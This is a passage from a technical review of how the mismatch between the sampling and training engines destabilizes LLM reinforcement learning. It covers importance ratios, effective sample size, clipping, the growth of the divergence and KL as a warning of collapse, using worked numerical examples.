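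KL tracks the first reasonably well but the second poorly. An example is a pair of policies that differ only in the probability they assign to a rare token, compared before and after swapping their roles.

| μ | π | TV | χ² | KL(μ‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.9999, 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.036 |
| 0.9999, 0.0001 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.0095 |

The second case has a hundred times the chi-square divergence and about a quarter of the KL. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), so a low KL limits the bias. The variance has no such limit, because a token that the sampler almost never picks adds almost nothing to KL(μ‖π) but can have an enormous ratio when it is picked.

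### A bound that grows with the square of length

Zhang and colleagues bound the gradient error when a trainer samples from μ and applies no ratio at all:

‖gradient used − true gradient‖ ≤ 2 × B × Δ × T²

The theorem assumes that the reward is 0 or 1, that the total variation distance between the engines' next-token distributions is at most Δ in every context, and that the gradient of a single token's log-probability has a norm of at most B.

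One factor of T in the bound arises because each token can add up to Δ to the distance between the engines' distributions over text, so the distance may reach TΔ after T tokens. The other arises because the gradient is a sum of T token terms, and the accumulated distance can distort each one. Doubling the response length therefore quadruples the bound, which is why Zhang and colleagues treat a surge in response length as a warning.

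The bound is a very loose prediction of the actual error. The two gradients can't be more than 2BT apart, because each has a norm of at most BT, and the bound exceeds that limit once T is greater than 1/Δ. With token ratios that vary by 2%, Δ is roughly 0.008, so the bound stops being informative after about 125 tokens. It assumes that every disagreement pushes in the same harmful direction, but the theorem doesn't show that real disagreements do.

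Li and colleagues find a similar problem with a classical bound on a different quantity, the gap between the true objective and its token-level surrogate. At 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL of 0.0001 per token, that bound is 1,677, for a reward that cannot exceed 1. Their own bounds grow more slowly with response length T, as T^1.5 or T. If the KL over the whole response is 0.01, they lower the figure to between 4 and 8, which is still several times the maximum reward. All of these bounds also depend on the largest token-level divergence over every context the model might reach, which cannot be determined from an average.

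Weighting each token by its own ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the drift in the preceding text, so Li and Liu still get a bias of order T²Δ. They consider this bias tolerable when the whole gap between the policies comes from weight updates, which clipping can restrain, and much riskier when engine mismatch contributes a large share.

The full response ratio removes the bias, as Li and Liu prove in the second part of their series. For any quantity f, the sum of μ(y) × (π(y)/μ(y)) × f(y) equals the sum of π(y) × f(y), which is the intended average. But the variance can grow as fast as (1 + χ²)^T, where χ² is the largest token-level value.

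### Effective sample size in a worked example

A batch of weighted responses contains less information than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, write as

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size equals the batch size when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single response dominates. For a large batch, the ratio of effective sample size to batch size tends to 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² now refers to whole responses.

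Suppose the tokens' log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. For the ratio to average 1, the mean log-ratio must be −0.0002, so the KL is 0.0002 per token. Over T tokens, the log of the response ratio w is also normal, with variance 0.0004 × T. The average of w² is then exp(0.0004 × T), and the effective share of the batch is exp(−0.0004 × T).

| Tokens | KL over the response | Effective share of the batch | Out of 1,024 responses |
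|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 96% | 984 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 67% | 686 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2% | 19 |

The engines are the same in all three rows, and a dashboard that plots KL per token would show 0.0002 for each. At 10,000 tokens, the median response has a weight of 0.14, while about one in 44 has a weight above 7.4.

Under these assumptions, the effective share is exp(−2 × KL), where KL is summed over the response, so the share halves once that sum reaches 0.35. At a KL of 0.0002 per token, this takes about 1,700 tokens, and at 0.001 per token, about 350. Real log-ratios within a response are probably not independent. If the log-ratios of neighboring tokens tend to deviate in the same direction, the share falls faster.

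The effective size measured on a single batch is also likely to be too high. In the 10,000-token case, half of the average of w² comes from heavily weighted responses that turn up about once in 30,000 draws. Most batches of 1,024 contain none of these responses, and a batch that does contain one will have a very different gradient.

Huang and colleagues approximate the variance of the weighted gradient as the variance of one response's gradient divided by the effective sample size. This approximation holds when the weights are only weakly correlated with the gradients. With an effective size of 19, an update from 1,024 responses is as noisy as one from 19 equally weighted responses, so its standard error is about seven times larger than if all 1,024 had equal weight.

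The expected sequence appeared when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on competition math with data up to ten updates old. The effective sample size deteriorated and then collapsed, after which the KL spiked and reward fell sharply. This happened even though the trainer capped response ratios at 8. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) describes the same chain of events. The order fits the idea that noisy gradients cause training to collapse, but it isn't proof, because effective sample size and KL are computed from the same ratios and effective sample size is more sensitive to outliers.

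SWIFT logs a response-level chi-square, `chi2_seq`, that can be misleading because it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. This keeps the values on a scale similar to the token-level metric but removes the compounding. In the 10,000-token example, the true response-level χ² is 54, while `chi2_seq` would be about −0.0004.

### Why real ratios have heavier tails

The normal distribution understates how much the two engines can differ on a single token. If the log of the ratio between their probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.02, a token on which they differ by a factor of 40 would be more than 180 standard deviations from the mean.

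Yu and colleagues explain where large ratios come from with an exact identity. Let p be the probability of the sampled token under π_old and q its probability under μ, so the engine-mismatch ratio is k = p/q (no relation to the estimators k1 and k3). Let ε be the difference in log-odds between the engines, log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)). Then

k − 1 = (1 − p) × (e^ε − 1)

The derivation starts from 1/q = 1 + (1 − q)/q. By the definition of ε, (1 − q)/q equals e^ε × (1 − p)/p. Multiplying by p gives k = p + (1 − p)e^ε, and subtracting 1 gives the identity.

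The identity separates the mismatch between the engines from the model's confidence. If ε is 0.3, k is 1.17 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.0035 for one with p = 0.99. In the base model that Yu and colleagues measured, the typical size of ε varied by less than a factor of two across confidence levels, while that of log k varied by a factor of about 300,000. They therefore cap ε instead of k in their correction method, calibrated importance sampling.

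The identity also shows that the risk comes from positive ε, because k grows exponentially with ε when ε is positive but stays between p and 1 when ε is negative. In a model trained with reinforcement learning, tokens with k above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of k.

The architecture strongly affects how often ε is large. Yu and colleagues compared about 12 million tokens from a dense model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, with about as many from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones it chooses.

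| | Dense | Mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of ε | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Tokens with \|ε\| above 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Same share under a normal distribution | practically zero | 0.07% |
| Largest \|ε\| | 2.13 | 19.38 |

The dense and mixture-of-experts distributions both have heavier tails than a normal distribution, although rounding near a probability of 1 produces some of the dense model's large values. The mixture-of-experts tail is far longer than the dense model's.

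The effect on variance is large. On 510,915 tokens scored with a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, e^ε averaged 7.07 and its square averaged 9.2 million. Multiplying e^ε by 1 − p lowered the average to 0.16 and the average square to 22.9. In the normal example, the squared ratio of a token averages 1.0004, and a response would need almost 8,000 tokens for its squared ratio to average 22.9.

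However, another sample of half a million tokens could give very different averages, because one token with ε of about 14.6 would be enough to produce the entire 9.2 million, and one with a ratio of about 3,400 would produce the entire 22.9. The tokens also came from a snapshot 29 steps older than the model that scored them, so tokens to which the newer model assigns low probability may be overrepresented. The measurement is good evidence that a few extreme tokens account for most of the variance, but it is not a reliable estimate of the variance's size.

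### Large ratios under PPO clipping

PPO's clip limits large ratios only when the advantage is positive. Where the clipped objective is not flat, its gradient is r × A × ∇ log π_θ, so the ratio r scales the token's gradient. The table shows the effect of a clip width of 0.2 on tokens A and B from the earlier example, whose ratios are 0.025 and 40.

| Token | Ratio | Weight when A = +1 | Weight when A = −1 |
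|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Ordinary token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Token B | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Clipping removes token B's contribution to the gradient in a correct response, but in an incorrect one it leaves a contribution 40 times the size of an ordinary token's. If tokens like B are equally common in correct and incorrect responses, their contributions should cancel. With only the negative ones left, the average is −20, so clipping has added a bias without limiting the variance on the negative side.

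This design makes sense when the ratio comes from staleness. A ratio of 40 then means that recent updates made a token 40 times as likely, and if the token appears in a bad response, there is good reason to reverse them. When the ratio comes from engine mismatch, there is no such change to undo. For example, a token with probability 0.001 under the sampler and 0.9 under the training engine has a dangerous ratio of about 900. Li and colleagues give this ratio in their example but swap the two probabilities, which would actually produce a ratio of about 0.001, harmless here. In their experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, PPO clipping led to a larger perplexity gap between the engines and lower scores than token-level importance ratios did.

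Engine mismatch affects the clipped ratio only if the trainer reuses the sampler's probabilities. If the trainer recomputes π_old instead, any separate π_old/μ weight needs its own limit. Zheng and colleagues, for example, cap the token weight at 5.

### What gradient-norm clipping can and cannot do

Most trainers also clip the gradient norm. If the gradient is longer than a set limit, the trainer scales the whole vector down to that length. This keeps one bad batch from moving the weights far, but it doesn't change the gradient's direction.

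Suppose the ordinary responses in a batch add up to a gradient of length 1 pointing north, and one response with a huge weight adds a vector of length 10 pointing east. The total has a length of 10.05 and points 84 degrees away from north. Clipping it to length 1 leaves a step of 0.995 east and 0.1 north. The step is almost entirely in the outlier's direction and makes a tenth of the northward progress it would have made without the outlier. One such step does minor damage, but if it happens in most batches, the model drifts in directions unrelated to reward.

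The Qwen3-4B-Base run of Zhang and colleagues collapsed at around step 300 with gradient clipping at 1. The gradient norm may also provide little warning. In a tool-use run by Huang and colleagues, with data up to two updates old and a cap on response ratios, the norm spiked only briefly before the model collapsed.

### Leaving the ratio out

Ordinary GRPO leaves out the engine-mismatch ratios, so they can't explode. It treats every sampled token as if the training engine had produced it, which replaces the variance problem with a bias like the one in the "yes" and "no" example, where the gradient settled at 0.09 instead of 0.16.

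Raising a token's log-probability pushes up its raw score in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the probability the training engine assigns to the token, so the least probable tokens get the strongest push.

| | μ | π | Push with the ratio | Push without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.99 |
| Token B | 0.01 | 0.4 | 24 | 0.6 |

Removing the ratio shifts the problem from token B to token A. The sampler picks token A 40 times as often as the training engine would, and each sample contributes to the update at nearly full strength. The ratio would have cancelled this oversampling almost exactly.

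This may help explain how gradients can explode even when the loss contains no large ratio. In the on-policy runs of Liu and colleagues, GRPO's own ratio was 1 throughout, yet the gradient norm rose sharply. As the engines diverge, more of the sampled tokens resemble token A, and each contributes a larger gradient than the high-probability tokens that normally make up most of a response. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient with respect to a token's own score never exceeds the size of its advantage. Gradients with respect to the weights also depend on how sensitive the scores are to those weights, which can't be determined from token probabilities.

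Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B on-policy, with and without the capped engine ratio in the loss. Training with the ratio was stable and reached the best scores, while the run without it collapsed quickly and its entropy dropped sharply. They had deliberately made the mismatch large by generating in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit, so a run with closer engines might last much longer. Their first-order argument does not fully account for the result. For small δ, leaving out a token's own ratio causes an error of the same order as the pair terms that the approximation already ignores, and there are far more pairs than tokens. The token's own ratio probably matters so much because some δ values are not small.

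## Why the divergence grows over a long run

In many long runs, the mismatch between the engines grows, even though each engine runs the same operations at the same numerical precision throughout. Rounding alone would keep the mismatch roughly constant, so its growth suggests that training changes the weights in ways that make the engines disagree more.

### What happens when the engines match

In the VeXact comparison described earlier, Qwen3-30B-A3B collapsed with vLLM but kept improving with a bit-identical sampler. The runs used REINFORCE, which has no clipping that could hide or distort the effect of the mismatch.

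*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* repeats the comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, with a response limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 20,480. Reward and gradient norm again became unstable with vLLM and were much steadier with VeXact. The paper shows this result only as curves, so the size of the difference is harder to judge than for the larger model. Each REINFORCE comparison used only one seed, although VeXact stayed stable with all three seeds in the GRPO experiments.

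These runs show that the gap contributes to collapse, but not why it widens, because identical engines have no gap. To find out why, researchers have to leave the engines mismatched and change something else.

### Smaller updates keep the gap small

Zhang and colleagues changed the learning rate. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 math problems. Each step used 64 prompts with 16 responses to each, and they made one update per batch. At a learning rate of 1e-6, validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the gap between the engines began to rise sharply.

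The smoothed gradient norm rose along with the gap. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as growing noise, because the useful part of the gradient should shrink as the model learns the problems. That is plausible, but a norm combines signal, bias and noise, and they did not measure the three separately. Repeated passes over the same problems do not seem to be the cause, since the model collapsed later when trained on a quarter of the dataset than when trained on all of it.

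Lowering the learning rate to 1e-7 suppressed the mismatch. The slower run differed from the faster one in more than speed. It progressed unevenly, with a sudden jump at around step 1,500, while the faster run climbed evenly and then collapsed.

A weakness of this comparison is that, by step 1,500, the slow run's learning rates add up to only 150 steps at the higher rate. If the gap depended only on how far the weights had moved, the slow run would not yet have reached the point where the fast one failed.

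Zhang and colleagues report in their original post that a run with a decaying learning rate kept the mismatch low for nearly 3,000 steps. Suppose that run followed the schedule in the later paper, which halves the rate every 204 steps until it reaches 1e-7. Its learning rates would then add up to about 600 steps at the initial rate, twice as many as the constant-rate run took to collapse. This sum is a crude measure of how far the weights moved, because successive steps partly cancel, but it suggests that the size of each step matters as well as the total movement.

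### Response length accounts for part of the growth

Responses suddenly became longer about 200 steps before the collapse. In the Qwen3-4B-Base run, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 110. Qwen3-8B-Base had the same surge at around step 90.

Longer responses make a constant token-level gap more harmful, since the bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length. They can also inflate the measured divergence. Zhang and colleagues define their indicator as the absolute difference between the engines' log-probabilities for a whole response, and their formula, as written, does not divide by length. Tripling the length would then multiply the indicator by about 1.7 if token errors had random signs, and by 3 if they all had the same sign. Software that follows the usual definition of perplexity avoids this by dividing by length.

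Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because it surged within a few steps and the mismatch rose sharply only much later. Zhang and colleagues suggest that after the gradients become less reliable, the weights need time to drift into a bad region.

Measurements by token position also suggest that the model changed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two engines' log-probabilities at different positions in the responses of a mixture-of-experts model. At step 0, the differences were already noticeable and varied more at later positions. After training, they were larger across positions, including early ones. Longer responses can't explain the increase at early positions because they only add later ones, so the engines must have come to disagree more over the same amount of text.

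Growth in the KL per token and growth in response length multiply. If the KL per token rises from 0.0001 to 0.00035 while responses grow from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, the KL over a response rises from 0.1 to 1.05. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the effective sample size then falls from 82% to 12% of the batch.

### Sharper regions of the loss

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that late in training, the weights move into regions where the loss has higher curvature, and that this amplifies numerical differences. A rounding error inside the model changes a log-probability by roughly the size of the error times the model's sensitivity to it. If the sensitivity doubles, the typical log-ratio doubles and the KL divergence quadruples, even if the rounding errors stay the same size.

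The learning-rate experiments fit this idea but don't test it, because they don't measure curvature. A direct test would add the same small disturbance to checkpoints from different stages of a run and compare how much the output changes. Zhang and colleagues call the link between numerical stability and the shape of the loss an open question.

*Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) reports that some weights combine high task performance with low mismatch. This gives some indirect support to the idea that the mismatch depends on which weights training reaches, and that a large mismatch is not an unavoidable result of improving at the task.

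In mixture-of-experts models, the engines can also diverge by selecting different experts. Yu and colleagues found that rounding explains most of the differences between the engines' raw scores, but that mismatched expert selections make large differences much more common. Large differences became more common still as the selections differed at more layers. If training moves the router's scores for its top experts closer together, the same rounding error will change the selection more often.

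### A cycle of improbable tokens

Liu and colleagues attribute their failed tool-use runs to a "vicious cycle" involving low-probability tokens. The sampling and training engines differ most in the probabilities they assign to these tokens. These differences distort the updates, and the distorted updates lead the model to produce more low-probability tokens. Liu and colleagues consider the cycle particularly acute in reasoning and tool use.

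The best-supported claim is that the engines disagree most about improbable tokens. *Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) proves that the bound on the log-probability mismatch is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. It also finds that the errors on sampled improbable tokens are biased in one direction. This bias arises because the sampler more often picks the tokens it overrates. Suppose the training engine gives two tokens a probability of 0.01 each, while the sampler gives one 0.02 and the other 0.005. The engines differ by a factor of two on both tokens, but the sampler picks the overrated one four times as often as the other.

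Some evidence suggests that sampled tokens also become less probable during a run. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained with a rule that drops tokens whose probability ratio between the engines falls outside a fixed range. Over the run, the gap between the engines widened, and the training engine gave newly generated tokens gradually lower probabilities. The rule also dropped fewer tokens over time, so the count of extreme ratios can fall even while the engines diverge.

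Tool use may speed up the cycle by taking the model into unfamiliar text. In a small experiment, Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute token log-ratio. This percentile grew steadily in text after a tool call but stayed level or fell elsewhere. Constraining what the tools could return suppressed the growth. However, these ratios compare the model with a reference policy, so the experiment shows that tool output can produce extreme ratios but does not show that it widens the gap between engines.

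All of this evidence is observational, so the falling probabilities could cause the widening gap or result from it, or both could result from the same underlying damage.

### Biased token weights can cause the growth

In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured the standard deviation of π_old/μ across tokens at each step. This measure isolates engine mismatch, even though they made four updates per batch.

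The first correction weighted each token by a capped version of π_old/μ. It changed only the update, not the engines, yet the gap grew markedly more slowly, so some of the growth must come from the updates. The gap still grew, so either the capped correction leaves too much bias or something else contributes.

Lowering PPO's upper clip range from 0.28 to 0.2 made the gap between the sampling and update policies grow faster rather than slower. Clipping whole responses instead of tokens produced no abnormal growth, which provided a stable baseline for adding specific distortions.

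| Change to the token weights | Effect on the engine gap |
|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.2, 2 or 3 where the token's probability is below 0.1 | Grows, and faster with a larger multiplier |
| Set to 0 where the token's probability is below 0.1 | Grows |
| Multiply every weight by random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 | No abnormal growth |

The sustained bias widened the gap, unlike the random noise. Even a 20% increase in the weight of improbable tokens widened it, and under the stronger distortions the model's performance declined irreversibly. This is the best available causal evidence on why the gap grows, because the engines and the rest of the training recipe stayed the same.

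The experiment does not show that variance is harmless, because the injected noise was mild and independent for each token, so it mostly averaged out over a batch. A few ratios of 40 or 400 would not average out. The experiment shows that biased weights can widen the gap, but not that engine mismatch causes most of the bias in an ordinary run. The slower growth with capped ratios suggests that the mismatch causes some of it.

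Dong and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a wider gap makes the token weights more biased, which widens the gap further. They observed that returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data often failed to prevent collapse. This would make sense if the damage began well before it became visible, or if the same engines restarted the process.

The growth was much larger in the mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one with 7 billion parameters.

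| Model | Early gap | Later gap | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (dense) | 0.01059 | 0.01081 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture-of-experts) | 0.01418 | 0.02664 | 88% |

Both rows cover the same range of gradient steps. The models also differ in size and training data, so architecture may not account for the whole difference. If no outliers dominate the standard deviation, the larger model's KL per token rose from about 0.0001 to 0.00035.

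### Drift when every response earns the same reward

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) identifies a source of bias. If every response earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, so the weights should not move on average, but they do when the engines are mismatched.

For one token, the expected policy-gradient update without an importance ratio splits into two terms:

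average of R × s = (average of R) × (average of s) + covariance of R and s

Here R is the reward or advantage, s is the score (∇ log π_θ of the sampled token), and all averages are over tokens from the sampler. The covariance is the useful term, because it links particular tokens to higher rewards. The other term is the drift. The average of s is zero when the engines match, because the probabilities always sum to 1, but it is usually nonzero when they don't.

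In the earlier example, the sampler gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, while the training engine gives it 0.8. Suppose again that training can change only the raw score for "yes". The gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the sampled answer with respect to that raw score is 0.2 when the sampler picks "yes" and −0.8 when it picks "no", so the average gradient is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.1. Because this average is positive, an update with a constant reward of 1 raises the trainer's probability of "yes" toward the sampler's.

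The sampler receives the trainer's new weights after every step and applies its numerical bias to them again, so the trainer doesn't catch up and stop, as it would if the sampler never changed. If this bias always multiplies the odds of "yes" by 2.25, and each round of training brings the trainer to where the sampler was, then the trainer's odds of "yes" grow by a factor of 2.25 every round.

| Round | Trainer's "yes" | Sampler's "yes" | KL(μ‖π) |
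|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.953 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.979 | 0.009 |

The model becomes nearly certain of "yes" without any evidence that "yes" is better.

Subtracting the group's average reward reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage still varies within a response. It is positive after a correct first half, so the drift pulls the trainer toward the sampler, and negative after a mistake, so the drift pushes the trainer away from it.

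Marek and Ryabinin tested this account by adding a small fixed disturbance to the sampler's weights while training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a number puzzle. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with group-centered rewards. When they stopped updating the sampler, training with rewards of 1 and 0 became stable. Both results fit a drift that scales with the average reward and compounds when the sampler copies the trainer's weights. Subtracting the drift term, which they call score centering, kept training stable under noise that made the importance-sampling methods collapse.

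Training collapsed earlier when the noise was larger. With DPPO, a method that drops tokens on which the two policies differ too much, Qwen3-0.6B collapsed at roughly steps 160, 80 and 20 as the noise increased. A small bias accumulating at every step would produce this pattern.

Most of this evidence comes from short responses and deliberately severe mismatch, so it may not predict how long an ordinary run will last. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base trained stably for 800 steps without correction, with its sampler running in 8-bit floating point. The vLLM run in the VeXact study used a closely related model and probably had a smaller initial gap, but it began to fail after step 280, perhaps partly because its responses were much longer.

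### Updates that fit the trainer's arithmetic

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* offers another explanation, that an update might raise a token's probability in the trainer by exploiting numerical quirks there, without raising it in the sampler. Reward would then fall even though each update was correct by the trainer's calculations.

To test this, the researchers recomputed the log-probabilities of earlier responses after each update. In the first 10 steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the log-probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

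The result shows that mismatched updates are less reliable, but not that they exploit anything. If an update raises a token's log-probability by 0.001 and numerical differences shift the measurement by 0.01 either way, the measured change will often have the wrong sign even if the update was good. The zero for VeXact is also surprising, because all tokens share the same weights and an update that helps most of them would normally harm a few. The test covers only the first 10 steps, so it can't show whether the problem gets worse over a long run.

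A separate measurement in the study gives better evidence of bias. When the trainer recomputed π_old, contributions to the GRPO loss shifted more for tokens with negative advantages than for tokens with positive ones. Random errors should not depend on the sign of the advantage.

### Whether the mechanisms agree on direction

Most of these accounts involve a persistent bias, but they disagree about where it leads. The Ling Team's *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on a model with a trillion parameters, includes a theorem that the sampler-trainer KL compounds. Let D be its value before an update and a the learning rate. Then

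next D ≥ (1 + c × a / 2) × D, once D ≥ 2κ/c

where c measures how strongly the bias raises the divergence and κ collects the other effects of the update. If the growth factor were 1.01, the KL would double about every 70 steps. But the theorem assumes that the bias points toward a larger KL, and that is the very thing in need of explanation.

Marek and Ryabinin's drift often lowers the KL. In the table above, the trainer moves toward the sampler as the model grows more confident, and the KL falls from 0.037 to 0.009. The drift raises the KL when the expected advantage is negative. If it pushes the trainer's probability of "yes" down from 0.8 to 0.4, the sampler's probability falls to 0.6 and the KL rises to 0.081. Drift can therefore ruin a model while the measured KL is falling, and it doesn't explain a growing KL unless the engines' numerical differences grow too.

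The accounts also differ on what happens to the model's confidence. The cycle of improbable tokens requires sampled tokens to become less probable, which Guo and colleagues observed. In the runs of Dong and colleagues, entropy fell as the gap widened, so the model became more confident overall. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a lower learning rate kept the gap small and preserved more entropy. A general loss of confidence can't explain these runs, although average entropy could fall while a few tokens became very improbable.

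A persistent bias in either direction may be enough to widen the gap between the two policies. Dong and colleagues made the divergence grow both by raising the weight of improbable tokens and by removing those tokens from the update. Perhaps a sustained bias moves the model toward parameters where rounding errors affect its computations more. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the larger growth in mixture-of-experts models, where a small error can change which experts are used.

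The identity from Yu and colleagues can help narrow down why the gap is growing in a particular run. It relates the ratio of the two engines' probabilities for a token to the token's probability and the difference in log-odds. If the log-odds differences stay the same size while sampled tokens become less probable, the gap is growing because the model is sampling different tokens. If the differences grow among tokens of similar probability, the model has become more sensitive to the engines' arithmetic.

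## How well the divergence predicts collapse

The KL divergence is a useful warning of collapse only if it grows before the reward falls and stays small in runs that keep learning. As with a medical test, its sensitivity is the share of collapsing runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy runs that it doesn't flag. Its lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the collapse.

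When failures are rare, even a fairly good test gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 runs in 100 collapse, and a KL alarm goes off in 9 of them but also in 18 of the 90 healthy runs. Only 9 of the 27 alarms are correct. The studies below don't report such rates, and each describes only a few runs, often in settings chosen because they were unstable. They can therefore show that a warning is possible, but not how often to expect one.

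### Collapses that came with a warning

The strongest evidence that the divergence can warn of collapse comes from a sanity test by Qi and colleagues in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. They sampled 40 responses to each problem in the MATH dataset from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% training accuracy on these problems, so a failure would point to the algorithm rather than the difficulty of the problems. An algorithm passes if its training accuracy settles above a high threshold, such as 95%.

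The experiments tested several algorithms in two training libraries, verl and Oat. Each step used 64 problems with 8 responses each and made four updates. In BF16, plain GRPO collapsed early, after peaking at 73% accuracy in verl and 84% in Oat. GRPO with capped token ratios lasted a little longer and peaked at 82% and 88%. GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of tokens, lasted longer still, but its gradient norm in verl became undefined after 1,200 steps. Among the BF16 corrections, only a version of GRPO that drops responses with large ratios remained stable, and it learned slowly.

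The mismatch grew before collapse in every algorithm that eventually collapsed, and stayed bounded in the stable ones. Qi and colleagues therefore call it a potential early-warning signal. The pattern held in two libraries with different training engines.

The sample is small, though, with only four collapses, all of which had warnings: GRPO and the capped version in both libraries. Even if those runs were independent, the results would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true sensitivity of only 47%. Counting GSPO as a collapse in both libraries raises that figure to 61%. The runs also shared a model and a set of problems, so they provide less evidence than independent runs would. Qi and colleagues judged the curves after they knew the outcomes and did not fix in advance how much growth counts as a warning.

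How well the divergence predicts collapse also depends on the statistic used. As the failing runs went on, the difference π_old − μ on some tokens approached its limits, with one engine giving a probability near 1 and the other near 0. But the lowest value was already about −0.9 in Oat and −1.0 in verl at the start of training, so an alarm based on the single worst token would have gone off immediately in every run that started this way, including those that stayed stable. Isolated spikes are also poor evidence, because verl produced some even in FP16, where training was stable.

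Dong and colleagues report a similar pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. They describe the standard deviation of π_old/μ as often the earliest indicator of collapse among the curves they watched. This makes it less likely that the warning is limited to small dense models. However, they don't say how frequently it came first or how many steps ahead the warning came.

### Counting responses with one bad token

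Because an average can hide a few large disagreements, *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles text, images and audio, uses a count instead. It counts the responses in a batch that contain at least one sampled token whose probabilities under the sampler and the trainer differ by more than 0.4.

They adopted this count after what they call an entropy explosion during reinforcement learning on image questions. The model's next-token probabilities spread out, and its responses filled with noisy, garbled text. In an affected response, the sampler might give one token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it about 0.01. The average difference on the other tokens was only about 0.001. The text generated after the bad token was also unreliable, because the model continued from a mistake.

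Token A in the earlier example has these probabilities and a log-ratio of 3.69. If the other errors in a 2,000-token response cancel, token A raises the mean k1 by only 0.0018. The geometric mean of the response's ratios is then 0.998, which looks normal. *LongCat-Next* similarly notes that some response-level corrections can fail because the many normal tokens average out the bad one.

The count rose together with entropy and the gradient norm, and reward eventually declined. The developers describe this as a positive correlation and a chain of events, but they report neither a correlation coefficient nor a lead time. The evidence shows that the rising count is part of the failure, but doesn't establish that it comes first.

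Token-level and response-level ratio corrections delayed the entropy explosion by only a few training steps. Discarding every response that contained a badly mismatched token, along with responses of unusually high entropy, stabilized training. This suggests that the discarded responses contribute to the instability, but because the two filters were used together, the result does not separate their effects.

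Longer responses can raise the count of responses containing a bad token even when the engines have not changed. If one token in 100,000 is bad, about 10 of 1,024 responses will contain one when responses have 1,000 tokens, and about 97 when they have 10,000. The fraction of tokens that are bad is a steadier measure of the engines, but the count of responses reflects the harm more closely, since a single bad token can spoil the rest of the text.

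A threshold on the absolute difference also misses rare tokens. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the trainer gives it 0.01, the ratio is 100 but the difference is only 0.0099, so the token could produce a very large importance weight without adding to the count. The count therefore suits failures in which the sampler picks tokens that have very low probability under the trainer, but detecting exploding weights also requires a ratio-based statistic.

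### A collapse that the logged KL missed

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reaches a less favorable conclusion about KL using the same 1,460 problems. The experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, making four updates per batch, and compared vLLM with the bit-identical VeXact.

In the recomputation run described earlier, k1 and k3 stayed nearly flat over the first 700 steps, close to their values in the healthy VeXact run, while the reward fell from about 0.87 to about 0.40. The paper concludes that KL estimators "are not sufficient indicators" of this kind of failure.

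The conclusion holds for the KL that the researchers plotted, but they computed that KL from the PPO ratio. When the training engine recomputes the sampled tokens' log-probabilities, this ratio leaves out the mismatch between the sampling and training engines.

Suppose the sampler gave token A a probability of 0.4, the training engine gives it 0.01, and an update then raises the training engine's probability to 0.0101. Comparing the training engine's probabilities before and after the update shows only a 1% change and misses the 40-fold gap between the sampler and the training engine.

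| Ratio | Value | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_θ/π_old (logged) | 1.01 | −0.010 | 0.00005 |
| π_old/μ (not logged) | 0.025 | 3.69 | 2.71 |

The logged values correspond to a 1% policy change and would be the same if the engines agreed perfectly. The flat curves therefore show only that staleness stayed low while the run failed.

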